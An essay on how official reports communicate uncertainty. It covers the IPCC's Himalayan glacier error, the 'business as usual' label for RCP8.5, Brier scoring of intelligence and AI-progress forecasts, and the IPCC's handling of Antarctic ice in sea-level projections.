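The IPCC cited a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF. WWF had taken the date from a 1999 article in New Scientist magazine, which was based on an interview with the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain. Hasnain later told the magazine that the remark had been speculative. The IPCC's sentence, including the words "very high", closely matches one in a 1999 issue of the Indian environmental magazine Down to Earth. The IPCC had therefore copied the likelihood along with the claim, without judging it.

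The next sentence in the chapter was also wrong, with a forecast that the glaciers' total area would probably shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. The figures seem to come from a 1996 estimate by the Russian glaciologist Vladimir Kotlyakov, which covered all glaciers outside the polar regions and gave the year as 2350. The chapter's own figure for the area of the Himalayan glaciers, a few lines earlier, was about 30,000 square kilometres. A reader who knew nothing about glaciers could have seen that something was wrong, since glaciers that have vanished cannot also cover 100,000 square kilometres.

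Reviewers asked about the claim. Japan's government, commenting on a draft, asked how certain the claim was. The authors edited the passage but kept the date.

Late in 2009 an Indian government paper disputed the claim that the glaciers were melting so fast, and the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed the paper as "voodoo science". In January 2010 glaciologists explained in *Science* that, for the claim to be true, the ice would have to melt about 25 times faster than it had in the previous four decades. The IPCC then admitted that it had not properly applied its own rules on evidence and that the paragraph relied on "poorly substantiated estimates".

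The claim never reached the summary for policymakers, so summary writing did no damage in this case. Journalists and campaigners found it in the chapter and quoted it as the IPCC's. A weak claim can therefore attract attention even in a long, technical chapter.

The United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council's 2010 report found that IPCC authors had not dealt properly with reviewers' doubts. It recommended that review editors make sure authors respond to such comments, and that authors clearly flag sources no journal had reviewed. It also found that the 2007 volume on impacts gave high confidence to some statements that had little evidence. This outside review led to the 2010 guidance note, with its grades for evidence and agreement.

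Those grades would have made the mistake harder to make, because an author who has to grade the evidence for a claim about 2035 has to look at that evidence, and a single unreviewed report is "limited" at best. But an author who trusts the report without checking where it got the date could still choose the wrong grade. Only tracing the claim to its origin would have caught this error for certain. That takes time, so authors could start with claims that give a precise date, come from outside the research literature and would alarm people if true.

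### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

The fourth label was attached to the scenario's name. Climate modellers need shared assumptions about future emissions to compare their results, and from 2011 they used four sets, called representative concentration pathways. RCP8.5 was the highest. The number, which some readers mistake for a temperature, is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that human influence would add to the climate system by 2100.

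McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, explain that scientists placed RCP8.5 at about the 90th percentile of the published scenarios in which governments adopt no climate policy. That percentile is a rank in a collection of model runs, not the probability that RCP8.5 will happen. The assumption that governments would adopt no climate policy was itself uncertain.

Many researchers nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual". Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, attribute this partly to poor communication between the energy modellers who write scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. But the phrase was used from the beginning. *Forecasts of the trend in global-mean temperature to 2100* (2020) quotes a 2011 description of RCP8.5 as "a relatively conservative business as usual case". An energy modeller could take that to mean one of several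 possible worlds without climate policy, but most other people take it to mean what will happen if things go on as they are. *Weathering Adaptation* (2019), a paper on planning electricity grids, uses the phrase in the second sense, for a path on which emissions keep rising at current rates.

Critics attacked the assumptions as well as the name. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued that RCP8.5 needed a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, which they considered exceptionally unlikely. In 2020 Hausfather and Peters asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. Emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s but then levelled off, and over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5, a middle pathway.

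Defenders reply that a high-end scenario was never meant to be likely. Planners need to know about risks that appear only at high levels of warming. Warming can also release more carbon dioxide and methane from natural sources, so moderate human emissions might have effects that modellers expected only from higher ones. Some researchers added that total emissions since the start of the scenario were still consistent with it. That last argument has weakened every year since emissions flattened, but the others hold regardless of how much coal is burned.

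The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Someone designing a dam to survive the worst plausible flood has a good reason to use a high-end scenario, but someone estimating the average cost of climate change does not, unless they also include the lower ones. Treating RCP8.5 as the expected course also makes past climate policy look more than twice as effective as it was. The world's present course leads to about 1.7°C less warming by 2100 than RCP8.5 does. Hausfather and colleagues think that progress in policy and technology accounts for only about 0.7°C of that, because the average no-policy scenario would have produced about 3.5°C of warming, less than RCP8.5.

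The scenarios for the IPCC's seventh assessment do not include RCP8.5 or its successor, SSP5-8.5. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, judge that such high emissions "have become implausible", because renewable energy is cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and emissions have followed a lower path. In the new High scenario, governments abandon existing policies. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new sets through the same simple climate model and got 3.3°C of warming by 2100 for High and 4.7°C for SSP5-8.5.

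In May 2026 President Trump posted that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. The IPCC neither wrote nor retired the scenario in question, RCP8.5. RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, pointed out that modellers replace the whole set of scenarios for each modelling round and had planned this change for years. RCP8.5 was never a forecast, but researchers who called it "business as usual" had given people a reason to treat it as one. The 2025 order on Gold Standard Science was right that presenting it as likely is misleading.

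The retirement does not rule out severe warming either. The *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* from the World Climate Research Programme, which coordinates the modelling, warns that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond to a given amount of emissions.

The new scenarios have plain names, from Very Low to High, so readers will no longer mistake watts for degrees. They still have no probabilities. Van Vuuren and colleagues do not assign them because the methods for doing so depend on judgements that many researchers do not share. They require only that each scenario be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible, and expect the highest and lowest to be less likely than those in between. Pielke, a prominent critic of how researchers used RCP8.5, describes the new High scenario as exploratory and not a reference case,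 which suggests that its purpose is clearer this time.

Medium is now the scenario name most likely to mislead. The scenario assumes that governments keep their 2025 policies, neither strengthening nor weakening them. Hausfather reports the developers' warning against treating it as the "most likely" scenario, but that warning is in the text, and people will see the name in graph legends. Readers who see Medium between High and Low will naturally take it to be the expected outcome. A name such as "2025 policies continue" would have made the assumption clear in every graph and quotation.

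## Are the forecasts accurate enough to print?

Protecting a forecast's label is worthwhile only if the forecast is informative. A single outcome rarely shows whether it is. If an analyst gives a government a 70% chance of surviving the year and it falls, she may have judged badly, or her estimate may have been sound and the less likely outcome happened. Researchers therefore collect hundreds of forecasts and score them together once the outcomes are known.

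### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the most common score in 1950, as a check on weather forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

B = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

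Suppose an analyst forecasts whether ten events involving foreign battery makers will happen. She thinks five are likely and five unlikely. Four of the likely ones happen, and so does one of the unlikely ones. Her score depends on the probability she gave each event.

| Probability for the likely five | Probability for the unlikely five | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.20 |
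| 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.20 |

With forecasts of 80% and 20%, she is off by 0.2 on eight questions and by 0.8 on two, so her mean squared error is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16.

The score combines two skills, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and what happens, so that events given 80% happen 80% of the time. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. Answering 50% to everything is perfectly calibrated here, since half the events happened, but it doesn't discriminate at all. The forecasts in the other three rows discriminate equally well, because the analyst sorted the events the same way each time. Probabilities 20 points too close to 50% and probabilities 20 points too far from it both worsen her score by 0.2², or 0.04.

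Discrimination matters more than calibration to someone deciding whether to print forecasts. A reader who knows that a forecaster is always overconfident can move every probability closer to 50%, but no adjustment can supply information the forecaster never had.

The Brier score counts every question equally, so it does not show whether the forecasts would help with a particular decision. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* raises this problem in medicine.

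### Analysts and officials

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from the Canadian unit that printed a number out of ten beside its probability terms. The forecasts date from 2005 to 2011, and most covered periods of up to a year. One gave a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Specialists checked the forecasts against what had happened.

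The average Brier score was 0.074, and 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. They accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by Philip Tetlock. The studies used different questions, so the comparison is loose, but the analysts clearly had some skill at forecasting.

The forecasts were also too cautious, especially on difficult and important questions. When Mandel and Barnes moved the probabilities away from 50%, turning 75% into 90% and 90% into 100%, the typical gap between the forecast probability and how often the events happened fell from about 13 percentage points to under 5. They chose the adjustment using the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably work less well on new ones. An agency could also hardly justify printing 100% for a forecast about a foreign government's plans.

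Mandel and Barnes could not score about 16% of the forecasts because they used words such as "could" with no number. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague for anyone to decide whether they had come true. Counting the forecasts without numbers as 50% forecasts worsened the average score to 0.097, which is still good. A bigger reason for caution is that some questions were easy. A forecaster who always expected things to stay as they were might also have done well on the question about war.

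The results of Friedman's recent tests of officials look much worse. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by giving every statement a 50% chance.

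The statements the officials thought more likely were true more often, so they had some ability to tell true statements from false ones. Their overconfidence cancelled out this advantage. Reading for two minutes about earlier participants' mistakes improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274, which is still worse than 0.25.

They also tended to overestimate the chance of whatever the question suggested. Friedman asked some officials to estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110%. An official report that describes one possible future may have the same effect on its readers.

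Most of the questions were about present facts, but the officials were even more overconfident about the future. Their results probably differ from the Canadian ones because the officials answered a quick survey on many subjects, while the Canadian analysts wrote about countries they studied full time. Results for US analysts fall somewhere in between. Friedman cites one study of 199 judgements on nuclear proliferation, which were overconfident at first and improved over the years, and another of 99 forecasts with errors in both directions.

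Researchers also disagree about how the accuracy of US intelligence reports compares with that of a prediction market, in which analysts bet on the outcomes. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner asked readers to estimate the probability each report implied, and found that the market was more accurate than those estimates. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* points out that the same readers' own forecasts, made after reading the reports, were slightly more accurate than the market. The reports may therefore have contained useful information that vague wording made hard to extract.

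### Tournaments and long horizons

Between 2011 and 2015, the research agency of the US intelligence community paid five university groups to compete at forecasting world events. The group with the best Brier score won, according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*. The questions were like those analysts face, such as the risk of a naval clash in the South China Sea. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Tetlock, 2015) reports on more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made over two years. The same people kept doing well, so they were not merely lucky. Open-minded people with more political knowledge scored better, as did those who had training in probability or worked in teams. But events that participants rated 95% likely happened only about 85% of the time.

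When researchers rounded almost 900,000 of the tournament forecasts to match the terms that US analysts use, the forecasts became consistently less accurate. The loss on any one forecast is usually small. If the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the expected Brier score rises by (q − p)², so saying 5% when the true chance is 1% adds only 0.0016. But in the earlier example, that difference would have led the ambassador to evacuate an embassy that should have stayed open.

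Larger gaps between a probability and the words used to describe it have affected real decisions. Before the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961, American officers thought the plan had about a 30% chance of succeeding, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success", which he took as encouragement.

These results are about events months away, or a year or two at most. Reports on emerging technology often look ten or twenty years ahead, and a forecaster who makes one such forecast a year will retire before enough of them can be scored to judge their accuracy. People usually hope that forecasters who are accurate over one year will also be accurate over fifteen. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a monthly survey of AI experts partly to test this. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the plan to compare participants' short-term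 scores with their long-term forecasts, which will take years to produce an answer.

### Old forecasts of new technology

Some technology forecasts are old enough to check. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, of the Hudson Institute, listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In a 2002 review, Richard Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications had been correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. Albright thought the computing forecasts did better because they followed trends that lasted. In 2018 Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti reviewed forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They found the forecasts quite accurate overall, though accuracy differed greatly between technologies that handle information and those that have physical effects.

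Reviews like these can overstate forecasters' accuracy because they show how many of the listed inventions arrived but leave out important inventions that nobody listed. The judges also have to decide whether a vague prediction came true, as Mandel and Barnes found. Still, an official who had known these results would have given more weight to a forecast about computers than to one about, say, new fuels.

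For AI, recent forecasts have more often been too low than too high. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a check on the short-term forecasts from its 2022 tournament on extinction risk. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, both subject experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports more mixed results for 2025. Forecasts were about right on FrontierMath and on a test of AI research skills, but about 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test.

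### Three cautious reports on AI

Governments have also commissioned reports that advised them not to expect much from AI. In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs, reported on machine translation, which federal agencies had funded for about a decade, mainly to read Russian science. The committee compared human and machine translations and found that the machines were slower, less accurate and about twice as expensive. It also found no shortage of human translators. It concluded that useful machine translation was not foreseeable and recommended funding basic research in linguistics and tools for translators. Most American funding for machine translation then stopped for about a decade.

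The committee's findings about 1966 were sound, and its conclusion was roughly right as a forecast for the next few years. But the comparison could not show how long the problem would last. By the late 1970s a Canadian system was translating weather bulletins from English to French, a task with a small vocabulary and repetitive sentences. Free machine translation of ordinary web pages did not arrive until the 2000s.

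The British case depended more on one person's judgement. The Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to survey AI research, and published the result in 1973. Lighthill thought that industrial automation and the computer modelling of the brain both had a future, but saw little promise in the work on general-purpose robots that was supposed to connect them. His main technical reason was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that solves problems by trying possibilities can handle a small example, but the number of possibilities multiplies with each step. If a game allows 30 moves at each turn, looking four moves ahead means checking 810,000 sequences, and looking eight ahead about 656 billion.

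British funding for AI shrank to a few universities and recovered only in 1983, when the government launched the Alvey programme in response to Japan's investment in computing. Lighthill had noted that the best chess programs played only as well as good club amateurs. In 1997 a computer with faster chips and better ways of ignoring bad moves beat the world champion. But some of the researchers who wrote to Lighthill were less accurate than he was, expecting machines to exceed human intelligence by 2000.

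In October 2016 the White House's National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The council agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that AI with general, human-like abilities was at least decades away. It concluded that worries about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy, partly because the sensible policies would be the same either way. But it also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. That was 24 years away, so "at least decades" left out a substantial chance of an earlier date.

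Seven years later President Biden ordered developers to report to the government on their most powerful models. The 2016 forecast has not strictly failed, because its two decades end in 2036. Most experts the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in spring 2026 expected to agree this century that general AI exists, and the median date was 2050. Their definition required the AI to beat nine out of ten professionals at almost every task in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost. They also gave a 25% chance that they would agree by 2039, if they ever did, and experts on this panel have recently underestimated how fast AI would progress.

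Nobody can calculate a Brier score for any of the three reports, because none gave both a date and a probability. All three relied on good evidence or informed opinion about conditions at the time, and readers took the difficulties of the time as a guide to how long those difficulties would last.

### The forecasts printed in 2026

The AI safety report that Bengio chaired printed dated forecasts, which readers can check. Bengio and colleagues wrote that experts saw a 50% chance of AI scoring 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030 on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath. These figures come from the 2025 expert panel, but their description of the problems is wrong. The panel's question covered the test's first three tiers, where only a quarter of the problems are near the level of a top undergraduate. Half need a graduate background, and the rest need a specialist in the subject.

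The forecasts were for the end of each year. In July 2026 the UN panel reported a top score of 88% on FrontierMath. In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on the fourth tier, equivalent to solving 40 of its 41 unpublished problems. The forecast did not include that tier, which is harder than the ones it covered. On these scores, AI passed the figure for 2027 about a year and a half early and the figure for 2030 more than four years early.

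A single result above the median proves little, because half of all results should be above it. But the median expert gave only a 25% chance of a score above 70% by the end of 2027. A quarter of the experts expected faster progress, with middle estimates for 2030 of 90% or more. Bengio and colleagues could have printed this spread from the panel's results, and readers would have been less surprised. The experts still did better than the general public, whose median estimate for 2030 was 50%.

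The test changed as well. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records that on 12 June the group corrected 123 of the roughly 300 problems in the first three tiers and removed five more. Under the forecasting panel's rules, the organisers should try to use the April 2025 version if the problems change. If every faulty problem had a wrong answer on file, a model that solved everything would score about 57% on that version, so the forecast of 75% could not come true. Forecasters who meant to predict the ability of AI were therefore also predicting the quality of the test.

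The projection of task length was also too slow. It started from about 30 minutes at an 80% success rate and doubled every seven months, reaching several hours in 2027 or 2028. On 8 May 2026 METR, the research group behind the measurements, reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That is about 2.6 doublings, which would have taken a year and a half at the projected rate, but the safety report was only three months old.

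METR had revised its set of tasks in the meantime, which may explain part of the jump. The trend was already speeding up, though. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revision, estimates that task length had been growing about tenfold a year, or doubling roughly every three and a half months. Its author expected the pace to slow again in 2026 or 2027.

Experts were slow to adjust. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The median expert expected the record task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR's result came close to that before the survey closed. The median expert also expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected this in 2028. The experts were forecasting a sharp slowdown, because even with a doubling every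 seven months, a record of about three hours in May 2026 would reach eight hours in early 2027.

The OECD's "progress stalls" scenario was already out of date in July, and AI has moved further from it since. For example, every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover, when the test appeared in March 2026. Buntz (2026) reports in the trade magazine Research & Development World that by September an OpenAI model had reached 62.7% under the standard test conditions. It scored 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that lets it keep its hidden reasoning between moves.

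Hobbs and colleagues did not give the scenario a probability, so nobody can measure how wrong they were. Because it did not happen, a 10% forecast would have added 0.01 to the sum of their squared errors, and a 40% forecast would have added 0.16.

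## What is lost when a forecast is left out?

Accuracy scores cover only the forecasts that authors made. They don't count a warning that an author considered and left out, even though leaving it out may have been a mistake. Omitting a warning feels safe to the author because nobody can quote it later, but readers who needed it may be harmed.

### Two kinds of error

In statistical terms, a needless warning is a Type 1 error (believing in an effect that is not there) and a missing warning is a Type 2 error (overlooking one that is). Governments must weigh the same two errors when they decide whether to act, a problem that recent reports on AI call the evidence dilemma.

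The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot choose between the two errors without a value judgement. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so somebody has to decide how much is enough. In a passage that Wavell quotes, Rudner says this depends "on how serious a mistake would be". Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk*, gives the example of a researcher who accepts a hypothesis about a drug at a probability of 95%, but would probably want a higher probability if all the patients were children. Wavell objects that Rudner's argument covers only hypotheses that people accept for practical purposes, not pure research. Governments order official reports for practical purposes, so this objection hardly limits the argument here.

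Heather Douglas has strengthened the argument since 2000, in work that includes *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. Her main example is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer. Scientists have to interpret ambiguous data and choose between a model with a safe dose and one without. The evidence does not settle these choices, but the finding depends on them. If scientists wrongly call dioxins highly dangerous, governments will shut down useful businesses, and if scientists wrongly clear them, the public will go on being exposed. Douglas concludes that people whose choices can do this much harm ought to take it into account.

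Rudner thought scientists could not avoid value judgements, while Douglas thinks it would be wrong to try. Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) explains why Douglas's argument is harder to answer. A scientist could settle an open choice by rolling a die, with no obvious moral view involved, but that would not be a responsible way to decide whether dioxins are safe.

Suppose a panel writing a national report thinks there is a 10% chance that the sea will rise much faster than expected. If the panel prints a warning, a port city will spend $20 million on a higher sea wall, money that will be wasted if the fast rise never comes. If the panel leaves the warning out and the fast rise does come, the city will lose $400 million more than it would have with the wall.

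If a warning has a 10% chance of being right, printing it costs an average of $18 million (0.9 × $20 million for a false alarm). Leaving it out costs an average of $40 million (0.1 × $400 million for a missed warning). The warning is worth printing whenever its chance of being right is above 20 / (20 + 400), or about 5%. An author who prints only claims that are at least 95% certain is acting as if a false alarm cost 19 times as much as a missed warning, but in this example it costs one-twentieth as much.

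A false alarm may also damage the authors' credibility. Suppose it leads the city to ignore the next warning of the same kind, which would have saved $22 million on average. The false alarm then costs $42 million, and the threshold rises to about 9.5%. The authors should still print the forecast, but only by a narrow margin. Loss of credibility is a reasonable worry, and in cases like this one it can nearly justify leaving a forecast out.

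### Hedging until nobody can doubt it

Betz replies to Rudner and Douglas that scientists have options besides asserting or denying a claim. They can report a range, run several models, or say that an outcome is "consistent with what we know". If a hedged sentence is still open to doubt, they can weaken it further, until it is as secure as the statement that coal burns. In the extreme case, they can admit that they know nothing about a policy's effects, which is itself a well-supported statement. Elected politicians then decide how much risk to take. Betz models this approach on the IPCC's guidance on uncertainty, under which statements are weaker where understanding is poorer.

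Douglas had anticipated part of this reply. She thinks that judging whether a statement of uncertainty is accurate enough is also a moral judgement, because an inaccurate one can do harm too. Betz answers that doubts about accuracy disappear once the claim is weak enough. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* objects that IPCC authors still have to translate their claims. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that practical needs force science advisers to make value judgements.

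Betz shows that thin evidence doesn't justify saying nothing, since some hedged statement will always be true. But many hedged statements are true, and an author has to choose which to print and whether to put them in the main table or in a paragraph below it. Betz concedes that readers might ignore very careful advice, and says the question needs research. The IPCC's treatment of sea level is a good test, because the report hedged carefully and many readers missed the hedge.

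### The ice outside the range

The West Antarctic Ice Sheet could raise sea levels by three to six metres if it broke up, probably over centuries or longer. Much of it rests on ground below sea level, and floating ice shelves hold it back. The IPCC's first three assessments, in 1990, 1995 and 2001, judged a rapid collapse this century unlikely and left it out of their projections. Researchers later saw parts of the ice sheet changing much faster than their models could reproduce.

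*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) describes at least four options for the 2007 assessment: using the models with a warning, printing several rough estimates side by side, presenting the range as a probable lower limit, or adding up only what could be calculated reasonably well. The assessment used the last option and assumed that the ice would keep flowing into the sea at about its recent rate.

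The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* for that assessment projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s. The column was headed "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The text below added that the top of the range would be 10 to 20 cm higher if the flow increased in step with temperature, and that "larger values cannot be excluded". The summary gave no likelihood, best estimate or upper limit for the excluded changes, because the published research provided no basis for one.

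Many journalists compared the top of the IPCC's 2007 range for sea level rise, 59 cm, with the top of its 2001 range, 88 cm, and reported the drop as good news. Stefan Rahmstorf, an oceanographer in the German delegation, explained on RealClimate (2007) that the comparison was wrong because the 88 cm included 18 cm for uncertainty about ice. Taking that out leaves 70 cm, and adjusting for the different end date and the narrower range used in 2007 brings it to about 62 cm, so the projection had hardly changed. The headline number fell largely because the 2007 report left this uncertainty out of its range after the ice had become harder to predict.

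The table was also misleading because, for the highest emissions, it put a warming of up to 6.4°C beside a sea-level rise of up to 59 cm that assumed at most 5.2°C. Rahmstorf thought the extra warming would add about 15 cm. The models had also produced only 1.2 mm of rise a year for 1961 to 2003, when the measured rate was 1.8 mm. The German delegates tried to get this into the summary and failed. They also proposed taking the ice-flow estimate out of the range, so that readers could see what the range covered. Nobody supported them, partly because the authors could not recalculate the numbers quickly.

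Some readers made better use of the IPCC's caveat than the journalists did. Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, note that British scientists used it as a point of comparison when they built a high-end scenario for coastal planning in 2009. Kopp and colleagues suspect that other users planned using only the printed range. Nobody seems to have counted these users or worked out what they lost by doing so.

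### Why the authors left it out

O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, interviewed the people involved and read the drafts. The IPCC left out the forecast mainly because new observations had undermined the old consensus that West Antarctica was stable for now, and no new consensus had replaced it. Better methods of estimating the ice loss were on the way, but the papers describing them missed the IPCC's deadline. Several IPCC authors still think they made the best judgement they could at the time, and none of those interviewed mentioned pressure to agree.

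The way the IPCC organised the work also mattered. It had changed the chapters and writing teams since 2001, and the people who had to agree on a number had not worked together on the question before. The IPCC's rules did not require them to leave out a forecast for the ice, since other teams in the same assessment published wide ranges despite disagreement. The climate sensitivity team, for example, showed the full spread of published estimates.

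O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that the IPCC writers could have printed the range of possible numbers and stressed that they disagreed. Judith Curry, a climate scientist who often criticises the IPCC for overconfidence, reached a similar view. Her *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012) faults the 2001 assessment for being too sure about the ice sheet and the 2007 one for failing to explain what had changed, and favours including every plausible scenario.

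The IPCC (2007) was right not to invent a probability, but it should have included what it knew about the direction of the error in the table. The underlying chapter estimated that the projection would fall by 2 cm if the recent speeding-up of the ice proved temporary, and rise by up to 17 cm if the flow increased with temperature. Writing "at least" in front of the range, or adding a column for the ice, would have shown readers that the ice could raise the projection much more than lower it, without implying a probability.

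### Bringing the ice back

| IPCC report | Treatment of rapid Antarctic ice loss this century |
|---|---|
| 2007 | Outside the range, with no likelihood |
| 2013 | Outside the range, but probably no more than several tenths of a metre extra |
| 2019 | Outside the range, with advice to cautious planners to look above it |
| 2021 | A separate low-confidence case, with more than a metre extra |

In 2013 the IPCC again gave a likely range for sea-level rise, with a caveat about extra ice loss in the text, the chapter table and the summary table. It had medium confidence that this loss would add no more than several tenths of a metre. Kopp and colleagues checked how five regional assessments, written without help from an IPCC author, had used these numbers. Four took the likely range to have a 90% probability, when the IPCC meant about 66%. Four also tried to allow for extra ice loss, but only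 one gave the IPCC's caveat as a reason. The other three had presumably learned about the risk elsewhere, so the caveat had little effect.

The 2019 special report on the oceans and ice also told planners how to use the uncertainty. It said they could use the likely range of sea level rise, which reached 1.1 metres by 2100 for the highest emissions, when building structures that are easy to change. For critical infrastructure, it advised them to consider higher values as well, including those from surveys of experts.

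The 2021 assessment combined several methods of projecting sea level rise. If one method gives a central range of 0.5 to 0.9 metres and another gives 0.6 to 1.6 metres, the combined range runs from the lowest figure to the highest, 0.5 to 1.6 metres, and its width shows how much the methods' results differ. The main projections combined only methods rated medium confidence. A wider, low-confidence range added a survey of experts and a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight. With very high emissions, such processes could add more than a metre by 2100.

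The low-confidence case appeared in the summary's main sea-level graph after years of argument. Jessica O'Reilly and Michael Oppenheimer followed the writing team through all its meetings and conducted 71 interviews with its 18 lead authors. O'Reilly says in Clase's *New Study Unveils the Human and Scientific Dimensions* that the authors had "strong, diverging views" on the new research, and that scientists would normally have waited for the debate to settle.

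There was enough research for the low-confidence case only at low and very high emissions, but the world is on a path between the two. The report also called the case a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline" while describing the ice as a matter of "deep uncertainty", which means that nobody can agree on the probability, so it is hard to see how anyone could know that it is low.

Later research has been mixed. Scientists at Dartmouth College found that a rapid collapse of Thwaites Glacier, a large part of the West Antarctic risk, is highly unlikely this century, according to SciTechDaily's *Rethinking the “Doomsday Glacier”* (2024). The US government lowered its highest planning scenario for 2100 from 2.5 to 2.0 metres after the 2021 assessment, although California and New York City had already based extreme scenarios on the higher figure. However, ICCI's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk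 of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026) describes an April paper arguing that planners may need to allow for at least a metre this century and recommending that the IPCC keep the extreme cases in its next assessment. A city that followed the 2.5-metre scenario may have spent too much, which is a real cost of publishing weak claims. But it at least had plans to revise when the figure changed, unlike a city that had never heard of the risk.

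### The side of least drama

Brysse and colleagues think the 2007 decision was part of a pattern. They compared IPCC projections with later measurements and found that the projections were more often too low than too high. In 2001, for example, the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of less than 2 mm a year, but the sea rose 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than the models had predicted. Warming was about as expected.

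"Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?" argues that scientists value restraint and so demand more evidence for an alarming claim than for a dull one. Public attacks also discourage alarming forecasts. In February 1992 NASA warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said that it would issue no more press releases about it until it had "a complete story to tell". In 2011 a hole comparable to some of those over the Antarctic did appear in the Arctic.

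Scientists may also say less in public than they believe. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those in the IPCC's reports. James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist who expected sea level to rise by more than a metre this century, recalls being challenged in a legal case to name a glaciologist who agreed with him. He could not think of one, although many had seemed deeply worried in private (Hansen 2007).

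The evidence for a general bias is thinner than the anecdotes suggest. Brysse and colleagues rely on comparisons that cover a few quantities, and most include sea level. The IPCC's first assessment projected temperatures and sea levels that proved too high. One of their examples was that emissions were following the highest scenarios, but emissions have since levelled off. Three of the four authors also wrote the study of the 2007 decision, so the two papers are not independent. Brysse and colleagues say that only time will tell whether the 2007 range was too low. The IPCC has also made a dramatic false claim, about Himalayan glaciers.

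### The worst outcomes

A related complaint is that researchers study mild warming more than its likelihood justifies. Florian Jehn and colleagues searched IPCC reports for mentions of particular temperatures and found that warming of 3°C or more came up less often than its probability would suggest. The focus had also moved over time towards 2°C and below.

The Paris Agreement explains some of that shift. In 2015 governments adopted its goals of 2°C and 1.5°C, then asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C, so the IPCC naturally wrote more about those temperatures. Counting mentions also doesn't measure how thoroughly a report analyses each temperature. But the count suggests that governments are getting more information about their warming targets than about the warming that may occur.

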